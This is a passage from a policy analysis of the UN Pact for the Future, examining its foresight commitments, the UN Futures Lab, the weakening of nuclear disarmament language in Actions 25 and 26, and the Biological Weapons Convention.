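Many exercises begin with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. A scan covers "signals" (small, recent developments that might grow), visible trends, and the forces behind them. It may also include "wild cards", unlikely events with very large effects. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, used a scan in its *CWG SFP3 Workshop Background Document* to look for developments that could affect its strategy over the next ten years. One was growing rivalry between major powers, which makes consensus harder to reach. Its wild card was the collapse of the UN, like that of the League of Nations. A scan can also be much simpler. UNDP's *Foresight Made Accessible* (2026) describes a session in which staff of the UN's development and children's agencies discussed signals of change using simplified tools.

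The next step is to build scenarios. A common method combines two important uncertainties that are hard to predict. The government of a country that imports most of its grain might choose whether exporting countries keep trade open and whether harvests fail in one region or several. Combining the possible outcomes gives four scenarios. The team then writes an account of how each could develop from the present.

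The team can then test a policy against all four scenarios. A plan to buy emergency grain abroad works well if trade stays open and only one region loses its harvest. It becomes very expensive if several regions lose theirs, and fails if exporters also ban sales. A national grain reserve costs money in every scenario but helps in the worst ones. The government might decide to keep a modest reserve and sign supply contracts with several countries. It cannot work out how large the reserve should be from the scenarios alone, because that depends partly on how likely each one is. It also needs forecasts and risk assessments.

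### Testing Uganda's digital agriculture strategy

UN Global Pulse's *Scaling What Matters* (2026) describes in some detail an exercise to test whether Uganda's national strategy for using digital technology in farming would still work if conditions in the country changed. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had led work on the strategy for Uganda's agriculture ministry. More than 70 per cent of the country's 46 million people depend on agriculture for a living.

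In 2025, between 15 and 20 people from FAO and the ministry took part in four workshops. They tested the strategy's five pillars against different futures for government, funding, farming and access to technology. Another 30 people then checked the proposed changes.

The workshops exposed several weaknesses in the strategy. Some measures were too abstract and had little relevance to farmers' needs. Others relied on changes to official policy, which can take up to a decade in Uganda. The plans for raising revenue assumed a stable economy, and some of the technology could make farmers' work more complicated. FAO and the ministry revised the strategy to focus more on farmers' needs, avoid the slow policy changes where possible and allow for adjustments along the way.

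The exercise clearly changed the document, though it is weaker evidence for the value of scenarios in particular. Scenarios are good at finding flaws like the assumption about economic stability, but an experienced reviewer could have noticed the vague measures and the ten-year delays without them. Global Pulse also helped run the exercise it describes, and reports no results for farmers yet.

In a related project, Global Pulse helped UN staff in Uganda test their plan for 2026 to 2030. One future they considered was a fall in funding, which soon happened across the UN. The final plan includes regular reviews of the staff's assumptions, so it should be possible to see later whether the exercise made a difference.

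### The commitments on foresight

Governments promised more work of this kind in both the Pact and the Declaration on Future Generations. These are the main provisions in the UN's published text, grouped by who has to act.

| Who has to act | Provision | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Declaration, paragraph 24 | Use science, data, statistics and strategic foresight to ensure long-term thinking and planning |
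| Governments | Declaration, paragraph 26 | Use forward-looking impact assessments and develop "stronger anticipatory risk analyses" |
| Governments | Declaration, paragraph 27 | Invest in preparing for future global shocks, and use planning and foresight to avoid and reduce risks |
| The Secretary-General | Action 33(a) | Strengthen the UN's ability to use science and technology in its work, including "planning, futures thinking and foresight" |
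| The UN system | Declaration, paragraph 31 | Build a future-oriented culture, with skills in anticipatory planning, foresight and "futures literacy" |
| The UN system | Action 45(a) | Become more agile by improving five capabilities, one of them strategic foresight |
| The UN system, "upon their request" | Declaration, paragraph 30 | Help states make greater use of anticipatory planning and foresight |

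Governments make the promises in paragraphs 30 and 31 and in Action 45(a), and they control much of the money, but UN staff would do most of the work. In Action 38(b), which does not mention foresight, governments also resolve to make the whole multilateral system better at anticipating risks and acting early. Action 12 contains no foresight wording, although governments promise in its heading to "plan for the future". Its two commitments concern the UN's development goals for 2030 and a discussion in September 2027 of what should follow them.

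Paragraph 27 matters most for extreme risks. Action 54 deals only with responding to shocks, but in paragraph 27 governments also promise to use foresight to avoid risks. They add that the poorest people should not bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The paragraph does not specify any hazards or a level of investment.

In the Declaration, governments say they "will implement, institutionalize and monitor" its commitments through these steps, but they qualify this by referring to their own constitutional frameworks. A government could comply without creating a foresight office, publishing a scan or responding to someone else's. The main check will come in 2028, when the Secretary-General must report on how governments have carried out the Declaration. The UN says future generations is one of the themes assigned to its eight working groups and task teams following up the Pact.

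None of the foresight provisions names the UN Futures Lab, even though Guterres had set it up the year before the summit. Action 33 was an obvious place to mention it, since governments took note there of the Scientific Advisory Board, which he also created.

### The UN Futures Lab

Guterres proposed the Futures Lab in *Our Common Agenda*, and his office established it in 2023. It is a network of UN bodies and outside partners, run by a small team called the Global Hub. The Secretary-General's office chairs its steering committee. The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which manages projects for other UN bodies, handles its administration and contracts. In December 2024 the Hub had staff in New York, Geneva, Nairobi and apparently Helsinki.

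The Lab's programme document (UN Futures Lab, 2024) requested $1,877,529 for 2025, equal to about 0.05 per cent of the UN's regular budget. About 83 per cent of the request was for staff. The Secretary-General's office was to receive none of the money, and the document lists no other funding. It refers to a contribution from Spain, but its list of risks states that the Hub has no donors. Perhaps Spain had promised money that had not yet arrived. Either way, the Lab entered the first full year after the summit without secure funding.

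Much of the Lab's work consists of training and advice. Its *UN Strategic Foresight Guide* (2023) explains the main tools to beginners, and ITU cited it in its horizon scan. By the end of 2024, the Lab's community of practice had about 2,250 members across the UN, and the Lab had supported around 30 UN bodies and published three horizon scans, with a target of 15 for 2025. Its staff wrote the scenarios in the Global Risk Report and contributed to reports by the UN's environment and disaster-reduction agencies. In May 2025 the Lab and the International Science Council produced *Futures Thinking and Strategic Foresight in Action*, which has 14 case studies from the Global South, according to *Shaping the future*, a notice from INGSA, a network of government science advisers.

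These figures measure activity more than influence. The programme document includes targets for influence, but they are almost impossible to interpret. One target is to raise the "effectiveness of policy makers decision support" from 10 to 20, and another is to raise the resilience of the multilateral system from 30 to 50, but the document gives no units for either.

The Lab's choice of subjects also limits its contribution on extreme risks. The programme document lists eight priorities for the Lab: climate change, water, food security, peace and security, migration, education, inclusion and urban development. Some of these overlap with catastrophic risk, but the list does not include engineered pandemics, nuclear war or advanced AI. Because the Lab depends on partners for money and projects, it will tend to work on what they ask for, and most UN agencies ask for help with development.

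The programme was due to end on 31 December 2025, and the Lab's position since then is unclear. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the Quick* (2026) reports that the General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by 9 per cent and posts by 21 per cent, and that voluntary contributions for development and humanitarian work also fell sharply. The Lab asked for voluntary money, so it was exposed mainly to donors' decisions and only indirectly to the cut in the regular budget.

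Foresight work continues elsewhere in the UN. Global Pulse has its own programme, funded by Finland. The UN System Staff College (UNSSC) taught foresight to the Secretary-General's office in 2024, including the "futures wheel", a diagram for tracing the consequences of an event, according to its *2024 Annual report*. The College is due to merge with the UN's training and research institute, and the first phase of the transition ends on 31 December 2026. UNSSC describes the aim as a clearer entry point to UN training and advice. The merger could reduce duplication, which the Futures Lab listed as a possible source of confusion. But it would not replace a team with direct access to the Secretary-General, such as the Lab's Hub, whose head met weekly with his office.

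### The Scientific Advisory Board

Guterres created the Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023 to give him independent advice on advances in science and technology. Its members are seven outside experts, the chief scientists of several UN bodies, the head of the UN University and the UN's technology envoy. Its main job is to explain what current research means for the UN, whereas the Futures Lab teaches other people to think about several possible futures. The Board has covered subjects closer to extreme risk than most of those the Lab covers, such as how to verify claims about the most advanced AI systems, the subject of a 2025 brief.

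In Action 33, governments only took note of the Board and gave it no powers, budget or guarantee that it would continue. An earlier board with the same name, created under Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, had 26 members and lasted from 2014 to 2016. Guterres's successor could close the present one too.

### Whether foresight changes decisions

The Futures Lab's programme document calls foresight a "proven method" and points to Singapore, Finland and a UNICEF youth fellowship, but does not cite an evaluation of any of them.

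The research evidence is more mixed. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed how well several dozen companies prepared for the future in 2008, then looked at their results in 2015. The best-prepared companies were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown much faster. This is encouraging, but good management may explain both the preparation and the profits. Governments also have no equivalent of profit to measure whether foresight works.

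Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. In experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked freight transport experts to judge long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. Using a single scenario made the experts favour investments that would be useful in it. After considering several, they tended to prefer more flexible options. Foresight is supposed to encourage this flexibility, although the experts were making judgements in a study and did not have to spend any money.

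Scenarios can also make judgement worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who worked through detailed scenarios often gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. A vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely, so several vivid stories can inflate the estimates for several outcomes at once. This is a serious problem for work on extreme risks, where a team could easily judge a catastrophe probable because the scenario describing it is well written. Asking forecasters to estimate probabilities separately would help.

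### Warnings that nobody acts on

A more basic objection is that institutions often know about a danger and still do nothing. Forecasters began warning of drought in Somalia in August 2010, almost a year before the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Most large-scale aid arrived after the declaration, and about 258,000 people died. Rob Bailey concluded in *Managing Famine Risk* (2013) that the main problem was political incentives. Donors risked criticism if they spent money on a famine that never came, and some feared that aid would reach an armed group. Better information would not have changed either concern.

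Britain had a similar experience with pandemics. In 2016 its government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a severe flu outbreak, and drew 22 lessons from it. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had fully implemented only eight. The Futures Lab lists the same danger among its risks, describing member states that understand what lies ahead "but do not act in the appropriate ways". Its proposed remedy, to "revisit how different understanding can lead to action", restates the problem.

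Defenders of foresight can reply that Cygnus tested only one scenario. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 later found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it concentrated on flu, and a wider set of scenarios might have exposed that mistake. This is a fair point, but it does not explain why officials did not finish acting on most of the flu lessons.

Their better reply is that foresight works when somebody has to respond to it. *Institutionalizing Foresight* (2026), a brief by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), therefore stresses where foresight units sit in government, whom they report to and what procedures they follow. Three national cases help test this argument.

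Britain's *Future Flooding* project of 2004 combined four scenarios for how society might develop with projections of climate change. In the worst case, annual flood damage would rise from about £1 billion to more than £20 billion by the 2080s. For each project in the government's foresight programme, a minister was responsible for acting on the findings, and the flood project influenced the national flood strategy that followed. A 2006 evaluation by the University of Manchester found that the programme had directly informed national policy. However, the evaluation relied heavily on the views of people involved, and serious floods in 2000 had already made ministers pay attention to flooding.

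Finland has gone further in making politicians respond. Each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on the future and a permanent parliamentary committee replies. The OECD assessed this system in 2022 and found strong foresight work but a gap between that work and policymaking. If Finland has not closed this gap after three decades, paragraph 24 of the Declaration is unlikely to close it for governments that are only starting.

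The clearest results come from early warning in Bangladesh, where officials had decided in advance what a warning would trigger. In July 2020, a flood forecast passed the agreed threshold and the UN released money within hours. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that received nothing. Scenarios played little part here, but the results show how a rule agreed in advance can overcome the hesitation that led to so many deaths in Somalia.

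Such a rule is easier to write for floods than for extreme risks, because officials can measure a flood and have records of earlier ones. Nobody has an equivalent measure for an engineered pathogen or a war between nuclear powers, and waiting for a clear signal could mean waiting too long. Governments could instead require a named minister to answer each foresight report by a deadline and publish the reasons for rejecting its advice, though the Declaration does not ask them to do this.

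## Nuclear weapons and the danger of nuclear war

Early warning offers little protection against nuclear war, so safety depends almost entirely on prevention. Governments addressed the danger in Action 25 of the Pact, titled "We will advance the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", and discussed a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament in Action 26(a).

### Three aims in one action

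Nuclear diplomacy has three aims. Disarmament means reducing and eventually eliminating existing weapons. Non-proliferation means stopping more states, or armed groups, from getting them. Risk reduction means making it less likely that anyone will use the weapons while they exist, for example by setting up hotlines, giving advance notice of missile tests or allowing leaders more time to decide.

Progress on one aim does not necessarily bring progress on the others. A hotline may prevent a war, but it does not reduce arsenals. Cutting an arsenal from 5,000 warheads to 4,000 would do little to stop a leader from acting on a false alarm. Many states without nuclear weapons worry that the nuclear powers will offer risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament.

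The main treaty on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Most of them promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) promise to pursue disarmament. Four other states have nuclear weapons: India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

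Action 25 has five clauses in the adopted text published by the United Nations. Clauses (d) and (e) combine several aims, so the table classifies each by its most specific part.

| Clause | What governments decide to do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Recommit to the goal of eliminating all nuclear weapons | Disarmament |
| (b) | Recognize general disarmament as the final objective and an end to the danger of nuclear war as the immediate goal | Risk reduction |
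| (c) | Honour existing promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against certain states | Risk reduction |
| (d) | Strengthen the system of arms agreements, protect existing norms and take "all possible steps to prevent nuclear war" | Risk reduction |
| (e) | Try to speed up the fulfilment of existing obligations, including by joining treaties and creating nuclear-weapon-free zones | Non-proliferation |

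Despite the heading, only clause (a) is mainly about disarmament.

The promises in clause (c) are known as negative security assurances. Many come from treaties that ban nuclear weapons from whole regions, such as Latin America and Africa. The nuclear-weapon states can sign protocols to these treaties promising not to attack the members with nuclear weapons. The clause leaves gaps because it covers only "existing" assurances. When governments adopted the Pact, for example, the United States had signed but not ratified the protocols for Africa, the South Pacific and Central Asia. The clause also covers assurances made outside these treaties. These seem to include the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States gave assurances to Ukraine as it gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory.

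Clause (d) is the broadest of the five. Its phrase "all possible steps" could include taking missiles off high alert, but the clause lists no steps, so no government has to accept that reading.

The word "respective" in clause (e) means that each government promises to carry out only the obligations it has already accepted, and India, Israel and Pakistan have no duty under the NPT to negotiate disarmament. The clause also refers to "relevant international legal instruments" without naming any. Most of the means it mentions, such as nuclear-weapon-free zones, work by keeping states without nuclear weapons from getting them.

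### Where the wording came from

Much of the language in Action 25 predates the Pact. Its first sentence, on the devastation a nuclear war would cause and the need to avert it, closely follows the preamble of the NPT. The passage on nuclear energy follows Article IV of the same treaty, except that the treaty recognizes an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy for its parties, while the Pact recognizes it for "all countries", including the three that never joined the treaty.

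The Pact's best-known borrowing is the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on this wording in Geneva in November 1985, and the five nuclear-weapon states repeated it on 3 January 2022. The Pact puts the sentence in quotation marks but gives no source.

When Reagan and Gorbachev used the sentence, they also promised not to seek military superiority and endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arsenals. When the five governments repeated it in 2022, they added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. The Pact includes neither addition, so supporters of abolition and supporters of nuclear deterrence can both accept the sentence. The sentence also condemns only nuclear war, and a government considering the use of a single small nuclear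 weapon on a battlefield might argue that this would not be a nuclear war.

The sentence has not been a reliable sign of restraint. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the 2022 statement, and within days President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto special alert. The same words were followed by deep cuts after 1985 because the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to negotiate.

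Clause (b) comes almost entirely from paragraph 8 of the UN's *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly*, which governments adopted without a vote in 1978. Both texts make general and complete disarmament the final objective and the elimination of the danger of nuclear war the immediate goal. But in the Pact, governments changed the 1978 call for measures "to halt and reverse the arms race" to a call for measures "to avoid an arms race".

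This small change weakens the commitment considerably. Halting and reversing an arms race requires a government to stop its build-up and then cut its weapons, but a government can claim to be avoiding one while keeping every warhead it has, or even adding some, as long as it denies racing. The 1978 wording also referred to an arms race already under way, whereas the new wording refers to a future danger.

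The Cold War race is over, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. One could defend the change on that ground, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China's arsenal grew from 500 warheads to at least 600 between January 2024 and January 2025, and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernizing their forces. To respond to these trends, the text would have needed at least the word "halt".

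The new verb resembles the wording in the title of the five powers' 2022 statement on preventing nuclear war and "avoiding arms races". Diplomats told Shizuka Kuramitsu that the nuclear section came out of intensive talks between the five powers and the New Agenda Coalition, six states that campaign for disarmament (Kuramitsu (2024), in *World Leaders Adopt UN ‘Pact for the Future’*). The five were therefore in a position to insist on language they already used.

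### What changed between the drafts

The commitments became less specific as the negotiations went on.

| Version | Main nuclear commitments | Fourth special session on disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January 2024 | Call on the nuclear-weapon states to prevent use by mistake or miscalculation, be more transparent, rely less on nuclear weapons and plan further cuts | Consider its role, timing and preparations |
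| Rev.1, 14 May | Call on them to prevent any use or threat of use, intensify their dialogue and plan further cuts | Recommend that the Assembly hold it |
| Rev.2, 17 July | Make every effort to ensure that the weapons are "never used again"; avoid inflammatory rhetoric; rely less on the weapons | Recommend that the Assembly hold it |
| Rev.4, 13 September | The five clauses of the adopted text, with faster implementation "through concrete actions" | Recommend that the Assembly "start the preparation" |
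| Adopted Pact, 22 September | The same five clauses, without "through concrete actions" | Recommend that the Assembly "pursue work that could support preparation" |

Action 25 does not mention the nuclear-weapon states, which is the most important loss from the United Nations zero draft. In that draft, governments directed most of their requests at these states, the only parties to the NPT that could carry them out. Governments had agreed in 1978 that the nuclear-weapon states bear the primary responsibility for nuclear disarmament.

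The adopted text dropped the direct appeal to the nuclear-weapon states, along with the specific steps to reduce risk. The zero draft and the United Nations draft of May both included a call for dialogue on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. The zero draft also covered accidents and miscalculation, which are among the most likely ways for a nuclear war to begin. In the United Nations draft of July, governments would have called on the nuclear-weapon states not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The adopted clause (c) refers instead to commitments the nuclear-weapon states have already made.

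Guterres had been more specific. On 18 March 2024 he asked the nuclear-armed states to take six steps:

- resume dialogue
- stop nuclear threats
- reaffirm their moratoriums on testing
- act on their disarmament commitments
- agree that none of them would use nuclear weapons first
- reduce their arsenals

Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, used this list to criticize the Pact in *The United Nations pact for the future*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Clause (e) closely matches the fourth step, but Action 25 does not specifically require any of the other five.

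Several smaller edits also made the situation sound less serious. The first two drafts described nuclear weapons, not only nuclear war, as an existential threat. Governments had planned to "reverse the erosion" of norms against the spread, testing and use of nuclear weapons. They now promise to prevent erosion and no longer say which norms they mean, so Action 25 does not mention nuclear testing. Deep concern over the "slow pace" of disarmament became deep concern over its "state".

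Clause (d) is the exception, since governments kept its July wording unchanged. It was already general enough to need no further weakening.

None of the four drafts in the table contained a timetable for disarmament, so its omission was not a concession made late in the talks. The closest was a pledge in the zero draft to work towards a world "measurably closer" to being free of nuclear weapons, which would at least have required a way to measure progress.

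None of the four mentioned the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons either. The treaty, in force since 2021, bans its parties from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters can argue that the "relevant international legal instruments" in clause (e) include it, but its opponents can disagree.

The drafts also lacked a commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and Action 27(d), on military artificial intelligence, does not mention nuclear weapons. Such a commitment would have been a modest addition. In November 2024, two months after the summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China could probably have accepted the same commitment in the Pact, but we do not know whether Russia would have.

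### The fourth special session

A special session of the General Assembly brings all its members together on a single subject. The Assembly has held three on disarmament, in 1978, 1982 and 1988. The first produced the Final Document, which governments borrowed from in clause (b), and set up much of the UN's current disarmament machinery. The other two ended without an agreed programme.

The case for a fourth session rests mainly on the failure of that machinery. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's main forum for negotiating arms treaties, has 65 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block the start of negotiations. According to *Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world* (2024), a draft UN General Assembly resolution from twelve states, the Conference has been unable to agree on and carry out a programme of work since 1996. Meyer hopes a special session could modernize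 the machinery and lead governments to reconsider the consensus rule.

In Action 26(a), governments decide to revitalize the UN's role in disarmament, including by recommending that the Assembly pursue work that "could support" preparations for this session. They do not agree to hold it, so the Assembly can comply by holding more discussions without setting a date. The UN draft of 13 September would have recommended starting preparations, so governments weakened the commitment in the last nine days before the summit.

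The adopted wording is especially cautious given that some of this work was already complete. In 2017, a General Assembly working group agreed on objectives and an agenda for a fourth special session. As of early December 2026, the Assembly does not appear to have set a date for the session.

A session would not necessarily help, as the failures of 1982 and 1988 show. Governments that can block a decision in Geneva would also have seats in New York, and they would probably insist on consensus there too. But the Assembly, unlike the Conference, can vote when consensus fails, so a session could at least produce recommendations that no single state could block.

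### A first in many years, or less than before

Kuramitsu reports that Guterres called the outcome "the first agreed multilateral support for nuclear disarmament in more than a decade". A United Nations summary describes it as the first recommitment to nuclear disarmament in nearly 15 years and lists it among the Pact's most significant achievements. Mexico's foreign minister, Alicia Bárcena, praised the Pact for addressing the need for a world free of nuclear weapons at a time of high military tension.

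The claim is largely correct. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the last NPT review conference to agree on a substantive outcome was in 2010. World leaders had gone even longer without an agreement. At the UN's Millennium Summit in 2000, they resolved to strive for the elimination of weapons of mass destruction, particularly nuclear weapons, but at the 2005 World Summit they could not agree on a single paragraph about disarmament or non-proliferation. The General Assembly passes resolutions on nuclear disarmament every year, but it does so by vote, and several nuclear powers usually vote against them.

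In substance, governments promised less in the 2024 Pact than they had before. At the NPT review conference in 2000, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals. In the Pact, all governments only recommitted to that goal. The 2010 conference agreed on a 64-point action plan, under which the nuclear-weapon states were to report on their progress by 2014, and expressed deep concern about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any nuclear use. Action 25 of the Pact does not refer to any of these outcomes.

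The Pact is weaker on nuclear threats than the declaration Group of 20 leaders issued in September 2023. The group, which includes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Meyer notes that the Pact lacks this clarity.

Some of the strongest complaints came from governments that had allowed the Pact to be adopted. At the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), two weeks after the summit, Austria regretted "the significant weakening of the language" on disarmament. Egypt, a member of the New Agenda Coalition, expressed "immense regret" and pointed out that negotiators had deleted nuclear disarmament entirely from the Declaration on Future Generations. The United States said that, in its understanding, the Pact and its annexes do not change any rights or obligations under international law.

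Austria added that the disarmament wording was not "agreed language" for other negotiations. Diplomats use this term for wording that governments have accepted once and can reuse without reopening the argument. Austria was trying to prevent the nuclear powers from presenting Action 25 in later talks as the most that anyone could expect.

The Pact has one advantage over the stronger NPT texts because all nine nuclear-armed states belong to the General Assembly. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea had no part in the NPT undertaking of 2000, but they let the Pact pass with its restated goal of total elimination. This carries some political weight, but Russia dissociated itself from the consensus on disarmament, and the word "respective" means that the other nuclear-armed states take on no new duty.

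States that favour disarmament have used the Pact as a starting point. In the draft resolution of October 2024, Austria, Egypt and ten other states welcomed Actions 25 and 26. They then asked the nuclear-weapon states for much more, including taking weapons off high alert, stopping increases in their arsenals and reporting in detail on their warheads.

### What has happened since

The first test after the summit was New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. At the NPT review conference that spring, Russia and China expressed regret that the United States had not taken up opportunities to negotiate a successor, and urged it to consider a Russian proposal to keep to the limits for another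 year. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States wanted talks that included China, which refused.

The expiry of New START did not breach the Pact, because the treaty's terms ruled out a further extension. But governments had promised in clause (d) to strengthen the disarmament architecture, and the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, let its most important remaining limit lapse without a replacement. For the first time in decades, no treaty restricts the size of their arsenals. Either country could now expand its arsenal and still claim that it was avoiding an arms race and responding to the other.

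The review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never submitted the final draft for adoption because he knew it lacked consensus. The clearest obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

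That dispute had little to do with Action 25, so it would be unfair to blame the Pact's wording for the failure. But Flatoff and Kimball write that earlier in the conference, the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. By the end, the draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions. The same thing had happened to the Pact two years earlier, when general aims replaced requests for particular steps.

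Even so, the failed draft was in some ways stronger than Action 25. It would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). It also stressed that the nuclear-weapon states need to ratify the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, a passage the United States had tried to delete. It would have required these states to discuss their national reports in person with the other parties at the next review conference, in 2031. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) concludes that rhetorical support for the treaty remains strong but follow-through has been weak.

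The UN has made more progress on studying nuclear war than on preventing it. In December 2024 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, following a proposal led by Ireland and New Zealand. Guterres appointed its 21 members in July 2025. Their task is to examine what a nuclear war would do to the climate, public health, farming and the world economy, from the local to the planetary scale. The UN's last comparable study was in the late 1980s.

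The panel could help settle questions that matter for other parts of the Pact, such as how severe a famine a regional nuclear war would cause. Better evidence might also change opinions about the importance of weapons of mass destruction, which respondents to the 2024 risk survey ranked only sixteenth of 28 risks.

The panel comes from a separate proposal that its supporters put to a vote, not from Action 25, which contains no commitment to research. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 144 states voted for the proposal, 30 abstained, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. If the proposal had been negotiated by consensus, as the Pact was, any of those three could have demanded that the panel be removed. The panel's report is due in 2027, in time for the review of the Pact in 2028.

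## Biological weapons and pandemic preparedness

Almost every government has promised, under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, never to make biological weapons. Nobody inspects states to check that they comply, whereas international inspectors do check that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly building them. In Action 26 of the Pact, governments committed to strengthening the convention and dealing with biological risks of every origin. They did not mention pandemics, on which they were holding separate and difficult talks at WHO.

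### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

In Action 26(c) of the Pact, governments promise to get better at anticipating, preventing and preparing for biological risks, "whether caused by natural, accidental or deliberate release of biological agents". Separate institutions have traditionally dealt with each of these causes.

| Origin | Example | Main international rules and bodies |
|---|---|---|
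| Natural | The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people | WHO and its International Health Regulations; the UN's food agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health |
| Accidental | The influenza of 1977, whose virus probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial | No dedicated treaty; national safety laws and WHO guidance |
| Deliberate | Letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people in the United States in 2001 | The Biological Weapons Convention; the Geneva Protocol of 1925; Security Council resolution 1540 |

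There are practical reasons for this division. WHO needs governments to report outbreaks early and let its experts in, so it tries not to assign blame. Arms control assumes that a government may be lying. If governments suspected WHO's doctors of collecting evidence for weapons inspectors, some would keep them out. Neither field took responsibility for laboratory safety because most governments treat it as a domestic matter, like factory safety.

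It can take years to establish how an outbreak began. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a natural cause. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The anthrax had escaped by accident from a weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention had already banned.

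Governments had recognized this problem long before the Pact. The International Health Regulations of 2005 require 196 states to tell WHO about unusual health events, whatever their origin. Clause (c) extends this approach to prevention and preparation, but it is much weaker because it names no institution, sets no deadline and requires no report.

Clause (c) also gives no origin priority over the others, so a government that worked only on bird flu could reasonably claim to be carrying it out. Yet the existential risk differs greatly by origin. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 for natural ones.

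### The preamble and clauses (b) and (e)

In the preamble to Action 26, governments call any use of chemical or biological weapons unacceptable "by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances". They also express serious concern about states that break their disarmament obligations, without naming any. They state their determination to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents as weapons, a phrase taken from the preamble of the Biological Weapons Convention. This is the only passage in the three summit texts that names the Convention.

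In clause (b), governments promise to pursue a world free of chemical and biological weapons and to make sure that anyone who uses them is "identified and held accountable". They already have a way to identify those who use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had a team for this since 2018, and the team has blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks.

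No comparable team exists for biological weapons. The Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, under a procedure that the General Assembly and the Security Council endorsed in the late 1980s. The experts establish whether someone used a weapon, but their mandate does not include identifying who. Governments would have to widen that mandate or create a new body to carry out clause (b) in full, but the clause includes neither step.

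In clause (e), governments promise to strengthen measures that keep all weapons of mass destruction away from armed groups and individuals. Security Council resolution 1540 has legally required every state to pass and enforce laws for this purpose since 2004. The clause therefore adds political support to a stronger existing rule.

Past attempts suggest that such groups have found biological weapons hard to make. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it had grown a harmless vaccine strain and apparently injured nobody. Such failures are less reassuring if the necessary skills become easier to acquire. Guterres warned in December 2026 that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological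 weapons* (2026).

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention defines banned agents by their purpose, so it can cover pathogens that nobody has yet invented, but this also makes cheating hard to prove. Inspectors can count missiles, and in 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. Biological weapons are harder to verify because bacteria multiply, so a small hidden sample is enough to restart a programme. The same tanks can also grow bacteria for vaccines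 or for weapons, and staff can clean them before an inspection.

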